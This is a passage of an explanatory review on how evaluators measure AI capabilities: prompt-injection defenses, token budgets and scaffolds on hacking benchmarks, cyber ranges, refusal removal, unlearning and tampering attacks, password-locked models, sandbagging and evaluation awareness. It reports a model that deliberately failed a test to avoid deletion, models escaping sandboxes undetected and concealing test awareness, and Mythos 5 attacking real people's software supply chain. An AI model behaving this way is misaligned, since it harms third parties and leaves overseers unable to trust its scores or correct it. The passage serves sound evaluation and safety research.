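Training may have improved too. Nasr and colleagues note that the training-based defenses they broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance, whereas the image defense that survived had faced fresh attacks throughout training. OpenAI has now tried something similar with language models, using a model called GPT-Red that learns to write injections while the models it attacks learn to resist them. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers had in the same contest scenarios, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report high robustness for GPT-5.6 but say the problem is far from solved.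 Tests by attackers that played no part in the training would provide the most convincing evidence of robustness.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders also reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this question aside. They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how much effort it took to beat. They don't consider a defense secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. But they accept that filters are somewhat useful for stopping careless or unskilled attackers.

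Their own data give this argument some support. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to succeed with no defense and 46 with PIGuard, not counting the scenarios where it failed. In one contest task, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked on a Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. But such rates are noisy. In the task used to test PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often with the defense than without it on five of six models.

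Needing 46 queries could stop an attacker whose account gets closed after a few suspicious requests, or who has one chance to plant an email, but it is trivial for one who can practice on a private copy of the same system. Claims about how difficult an attack is therefore need a threat model, just as claims about robustness do.

It also needs a strong attack, because evaluators can measure only the cost of the attacks they know:

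cost of the cheapest possible attack ≤ cost of the cheapest attack found

In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded within 150 attempts in 27% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of the model, and in 66% when the attacker was Argon.

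## How much do budget and agent design change measured capability?

A small token budget or a clumsy scaffold can make a capable model look weak, just as stopping an image attack after ten steps can make a weak defense look strong. Several teams have measured this effect by changing the budget or scaffold while keeping the model the same. Their results range from no detectable effect to a score that rises from 2% to 71%.

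### Two hacking benchmarks

The largest effect comes from Google's Project Naptime, the source of Barnett and Thiergart's buffer-overflow example. Meta had published a benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which no language model did well, and concluded that models weren't yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model got a program's source code and had to produce a single input that would exploit the flaw, without written reasoning, tools or a chance to correct a near miss. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, let it work for up to 16 steps, and automatically checked whether the exploit worked.

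Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original test with more tries, which separates the effect of the scaffold from the effect of trying again. These are the buffer-overflow scores, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
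| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the scaffold mattered far more than the extra tries. Under the original prompt, those tries produced only half-credit answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited from the scaffold, probably because smaller models can't reliably chain the tool calls that Naptime requires. Gemini 1.5 Flash had been held back by a prompt that never mentioned there was a flaw to exploit. Telling the model that there was one, in a single added sentence, raised its 20-try score from 0.26 to 0.72.

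Better elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. On a harder set of memory-corruption tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76, but some of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55, still above the 0.32 from 20 tries with the original prompt. They also thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, so Meta's broader conclusion may have been right at the time, even though its test badly understated what the models could do.

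A similar correction happened on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which players exploit a weakness to find a hidden string.) Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the puzzles. EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, later solved 72%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) then reached 95% with a fairly simple agent.

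These three figures don't isolate the effect of agent design, because other things changed too. The 95% agent used newer models than DeepMind's test, got up to five attempts per puzzle, and faced a shorter list. It solved 81 of 85 puzzles after Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100, so it could have scored as high as 85% on the shorter list.

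Turtayev and colleagues also ran experiments that separate the causes better. With GPT-4o, the benchmark's original agent and a single attempt, they solved 30% of the 85 puzzles. Three different changes from that starting point gave these results:

| Change | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Ten attempts instead of one | 50% |
| A newer model, o1-preview | 57% |
| A better agent | 83% |

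The better agent writes down a thought before each action, a design called ReAct. It also had more software installed and could see everything it had done so far, so prompting alone doesn't explain its better performance. Adding a planning step by o1-preview and raising the limit on turns brought the score to 89%, and allowing five attempts raised it to 95%.

The agents sometimes submitted flags from other puzzles, which suggests that part of the benchmark was in the training data, so memorized answers may have helped. But memorization can't easily explain the rise from 30% to 83%, since both agents used the same model, GPT-4o.

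Better agent design does not always raise scores this much. METR (2024), a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a broken server or answering hard science questions. OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate to only 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant.

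Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with Naptime. METR's simplest agent could already reason and run code, while Meta's test had allowed neither. Improving a decent agent usually raises its score less than fixing a severe handicap, which can multiply the score. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, for which OpenAI may have done less training, and METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface.

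### Capability curves

METR gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had leveled off by that point. Such plateaus were typical at the time. Agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost of a run without improving the results.

By late 2025 this had changed, at least for hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by AISI and the security company Irregular in which recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That may be just a handful of tasks, since a later version of the suite had 71, but an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't do them.

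A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would hardly deter an attacker. Evaluators face a larger total bill because they need many tasks and several runs of each. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is a sensible way to study the economics of an attack, but a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay more per success.

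A capability curve plots performance against the compute spent on each task. Evaluators can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by noting when each run succeeded:

S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound. Scores at smaller budgets may also be too low, because an agent that knew its budget was small might use it differently. In a July review of capability metrics, METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

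McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's work to seven benchmarks and 12 models, though not every model took every test. Six models took the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, all in the same simple scaffold. It summarized earlier work when the context filled up and let the model submit new answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went beyond the top of the usual range:

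| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

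AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The usual budgets were already large enough to capture most of that improvement, so the small gains on these benchmarks don't mean that tokens are unimportant there.

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only twelve problems, each worth more than eight points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works. Someone asking a model a hard biology question usually has no answer key, so the lower figure is more relevant there.

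McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. A budget that was large enough for an older model can therefore be too small for a newer one.

### Time horizons under a cap

Many evaluators summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. The agent is often several times faster than the human, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

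To estimate the horizon, evaluators time human experts on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve. A standard form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve passes through 0.8.

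AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the 80% time horizon of the same frontier models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at 289 software and cyber tasks and recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. Even these cheapest solutions grew with the human time. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is generous for a ten-minute task but may end a ten-hour task long before the agent could have finished. (AISI reports a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Its round figures fit only if the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. Otherwise a task 60 times as long would need at most 60 times as many tokens.)

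A cap also distorts the apparent rate of progress. Suppose that every hour of human work costs an agent c tokens and the budget is B. If H is the horizon without a cap, then roughly

measured horizon = min( H, B/c )

With c set at one million tokens, two invented models would get these results:

| | No cap | Cap of 2.5 million | Cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
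| Newer model | 14 hours | 2.5 hours | 14 hours |

The newer model's horizon is seven times as long, but under the low cap it appears only a quarter longer. Real tests are less extreme, partly because newer models sometimes need fewer tokens for the same task. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time from four months to two and a half.

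The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's earlier analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved the six longest tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, so human time is an imperfect guide to the tokens a task needs.

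AISI kept the low cap in that analysis, knowing that it understated what models could do, because without it success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. This is a reasonable choice for comparing models, as long as nobody reads the result as the most that a model can achieve. METR points out that a score at one budget is enough when performance levels off early, but not when it is still rising at high budgets.

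### Cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that begins with exploring a corporate network and ends with taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, and found that no model could complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

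AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve its results.

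The networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, they lacked common defensive tools, and actions that would have set off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The missing defenders may make the model look more dangerous than it is. The token cap may have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. They may also interact, because an agent that uses 100 million tokens probably takes many actions, each of which could alert a defender. Extra tokens may therefore help less against a network that someone is watching.

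Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The caution was justified, as AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The earlier failure was evidence about one version of the model, and further training soon made it out of date.

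### When more tokens don't help

On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, all six models plateaued within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit more than 600-fold added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice can't test whether the advice is right.

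This counterexample is real but narrower than it looks, because almost none of the HealthBench runs used up their 10 million tokens. Nearly all of them ended because the scaffold stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

McFadyen and colleagues, who counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median, found that more answers did help. Taking the best answer in a run instead of the first raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. Splitting the same total budget across ten separate attempts raised it from 50% to 78%. Only someone who can recognize the best answer can get these gains, and the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues say the plateau could reflect a lack of medical knowledge, a limit of the automated grader or an unsuitable scaffold.

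A larger token budget doesn't always improve hacking performance either. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit on a hacking benchmark called Cybench, but a much larger budget brought only a negligible improvement. The model may have been wasting tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the same completed runs with and without a spending cap of $0.80. Without the cap, there were more successes on Cybench but no meaningful improvement on a defensive security benchmark.

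A larger token budget can help the same model more on one test than on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. But when METR (2026) raised the model's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens on a suite of mostly software tasks, its estimated time horizon barely changed. AISI and METR used different scaffolds as well as different tasks, so it is hard to tell which explains the different results.

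Extra tokens seem to help when an agent can notice that it has failed and still has something else to try. When it is stuck, starting again may work better. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents working on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the best way to split tokens between attempts depended on the benchmark. Ten short attempts overtook one long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the newest models sometimes did better with one long run even at the highest budget.

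More attempts also can't help with tasks that an agent fails every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts can help only on the tasks with mixed results, so applying the repeated-tries formula to the average success rate would overstate the gain.

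### Do scaffolds still matter?

METR compared its general-purpose scaffold with two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5, and found no significant difference in performance, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized these agents for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat its scaffold 51% of the time and Codex did so 15% of the time. One possible reason the agents didn't do better is that they were built for working with people. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

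Other comparisons found larger effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

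The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would normally be.

The results are easier to reconcile if the best scaffold depends on the model. METR compared each commercial product with a scaffold that already worked well for that model, and its preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did best with different scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed public leaderboard results for 18 models and found that the same change of scaffold could help some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth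 of the cost. An inefficient scaffold can therefore limit an agent much as a small budget does, because the agent runs out of tokens before it gets far.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring the most a model can do by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task could get closer to that maximum, just as a robustness evaluation can use the best attack for each image.

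## Can a model have a capability that prompting does not reveal?

Larger budgets and better scaffolds help only when a model makes a real attempt at the task. If it refuses or gives worse answers than it can, the score can stay low however many tokens the model gets. Gradient masking causes a similar problem for attackers, because the usual search gets no signal even though adversarial examples still exist.

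*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. In a test of French vocabulary, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary, since the dictionary would supply the skill being tested. A capability is hidden from evaluators if a reasonable prompt would elicit it but they don't know that prompt.

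Prompting can fail to reveal a capability because developers trained the model to refuse, or because they tried to remove dangerous knowledge through further training (unlearning) but only suppressed it. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. These causes can overlap. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that shallow unlearning, or training that removes only open refusals, could accidentally produce a model that quietly underperforms.

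### Refusals

Open refusals are easy to spot, but they distort a score if evaluators count them as failures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes tests of whether monitoring programs can still catch misbehaving agents. In one test, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. When the model made an attempt in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have given a score of

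0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

and the model would have looked hardly more capable than its predecessors.

Refusals offer even less reassurance when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that reports on earlier open models had mostly measured how often the released version refused. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

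Researchers trained a version of a released model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks. On a biology test that asks for long written answers, the released model had scored zero because it refused, but the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the experts even though its training included data aimed at this weakness, so its low score there probably reflected a real limitation.

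On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored lower than the company's o3 model on all but one, where it scored one point higher. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this fine-tuning, and OpenAI released the weights.

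This was a much stronger test than counting refusals, but the result is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and tried other methods only briefly. OpenAI also can't recall the weights, so people who have them can keep trying methods that didn't exist in 2025.

### Password-locked models

Nobody knew how capable gpt-oss could become, so nobody could say how much of its potential the fine-tuning had reached. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't:

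training data = { (prompt, weak answer) } ∪ { (password + prompt, strong answer) }

The score with the password shows what the model can do. Researchers can then try to reach that score without the password.

In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. On tasks with long answers, such as coding, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

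The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model supplied them, the password-locked model usually ended up better than the weaker model but worse than when it was given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse if models develop skills that no person or older model can demonstrate.

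Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognize a good answer, not demonstrations. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, it recovered most of the locked model's coding skill. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. When they locked a model so that it produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The skill was still in the weights, but no attempt scored better than any other, so training had no signal to learn from. This is the closest parallel to gradient masking in their experiments.

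A later study of password-locked models, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), tested prompting with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploration Hacking* that the study found fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. Some models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning have done so.

Skills that are naturally hidden may be harder to recover than skills locked behind a password. A password is a simple rule, but whether a real model shows a skill might depend on the context in complicated ways. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues also found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward.

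### Unlearning

When a model has been trained to unlearn something, researchers have to work out whether the knowledge is still there. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They kept eight snapshots from each method and added one published model, for 65 in total. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The original model got 70% right, and guessing gives 25%.

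A model can also score 25% because the training has ruined it, so they used a score that subtracts general damage:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general performance) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − chance)

The best method, representation rerouting, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 44 points and general performance by 1 point. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1.

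Che and colleagues then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its internal activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. These are WMDP-Bio results for the best snapshot from each of five methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
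| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator using only input attacks would have measured 28% accuracy for representation rerouting, barely better than guessing, and might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But tampering with the model brought back nearly all of it. Every method that left the model useful lost more than 30 points of its apparent effect within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The seeming exception, TAR, left its model hardly able to hold a conversation.

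Evaluators of a closed model may care only about attacks that use prompts, since its users can't touch the weights. Tampering can still help them, because it gives some idea of what an unknown prompt might achieve. Che and colleagues took the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model and compared it with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with a private AISI input attack that only the AISI-affiliated members of the team knew, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of 65. This suggests a rough upper bound:

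accuracy under the best possible prompt ≤ accuracy after fine-tuning (usually)

It is only a pattern, and the AISI attack broke it for five models.

Gentler kinds of tampering were better at predicting which models were most vulnerable to input attacks. Deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered less knowledge, but the results correlated with the success of the five input attacks and, more weakly, the AISI attack. Che and colleagues also predicted the success of the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when those four included tampering attacks.

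All 65 models came from the same original, and 64 were snapshots from just eight methods, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues also tested nine models for resistance to jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked.

### Knowledge that was never there

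Fine-tuning on biology papers might teach a model biology instead of revealing what it already knew. One way to tell is to fine-tune it on unrelated text. If that brings the biology answers back, the model must have had most of that knowledge already.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models that had never seen most of the relevant material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training data. The resulting models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, with no noticeable loss of other abilities.

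For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) to a model trained on unfiltered data. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had masked knowledge that filtering had largely kept the other models from acquiring.

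The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, whereas 16 steps undid most unlearning in Che and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and settings, but the gap is wide enough to be informative. A capability that returns after a few examples was probably there before, while one that takes millions of tokens to appear looks more like new learning. The line between the two is not sharp, and the difference may not matter to an attacker.

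The benchmark can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. A test-taking trick could explain a score like TAR's 36% after tampering, but choosing the longest answer can't by itself explain a score of 66%.

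A model that lacks knowledge may still have the capability if someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool might also supply. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They add that a model may offer little extra help when the information is easy to find, since a person could use the search tool directly. Evaluators who claim that a model is ignorant should state which tools and documents it had during the test.

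Less thorough filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. But after they trained both models in the same way not to refuse, the two had similar biology scores.

### Sandbagging

Developers know when they have trained a model to refuse or forget, but they may not know when it is sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

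Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, examine internal activations and compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

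The first team had deliberately made the task hard. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which looked suspicious but didn't affect their scores. These habits also confused the probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations.

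In a second round, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of five models correctly, slightly worse than flipping a coin. Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

But someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score was low. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the test in question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Training against refusals did not, and neither did training on demonstrations from tests on which the model wasn't sandbagging. The last result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on subjects that had never been locked helped little.

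Taylor and colleagues caution that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers. The method also requires a correct demonstration, which evaluators may not have for the hardest dangerous tasks.

### Noticing a test

A model that sandbags only on tests has to distinguish them from real use. There is growing evidence that models often recognize tests. According to IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who rely on what a model writes will miss most cases.

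凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure alone doesn't show how well the model can tell a test from real use, which also depends on how often it has the same thought in real use. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would give no information about which setting the model was in.

Nor does the figure show that the model behaved differently. The effect of test awareness on an average score is

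share of runs in which the model suspects a test × average change in its score when it does

A model can suspect a test in 96% of runs and still get an accurate score if it performs as usual. But a model that suspects a test in only 10% of runs, and scores 50 points lower in those runs, loses 5 points on average. It could lose far more on the few tasks that look most like tests of dangerous capabilities.

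Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the second factor. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI judge scored transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavior using readouts of the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so their difference doesn't measure how often the model notices a test without acting on it. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

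A model's belief that it is being tested could raise or lower its score on a capability test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a model's belief that it is in a test can be wrong, and may serve as an excuse for bad behavior. Such a belief could raise the model's score if it leads the model to attempt attacks that it would otherwise refuse.

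Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). To settle this, evaluators have to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to do this. With that access, they can use steering, which alters the model's activations, to suppress signs of test awareness and see whether its behavior changes. A change would suggest that awareness mattered, although steering may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

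## What should a capability score be compared with?

Even an accurate capability score means little without something to compare it with. If a novice with a chatbot completes half of a hacking exercise, the model may have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how much the novice would have completed alone. Designers of image defenses often compared their methods with weak baselines, which made the methods look better. In capability evaluations, a poor comparison can make the model's contribution look either larger or smaller than it is.

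### Before and after safeguards

A capability score measured with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user can get from a model, while a score measured without them estimates what someone could get after stealing the weights or finding a good jailbreak. Refusals can hide what a model can do, so the first score is a poor guide to the second.

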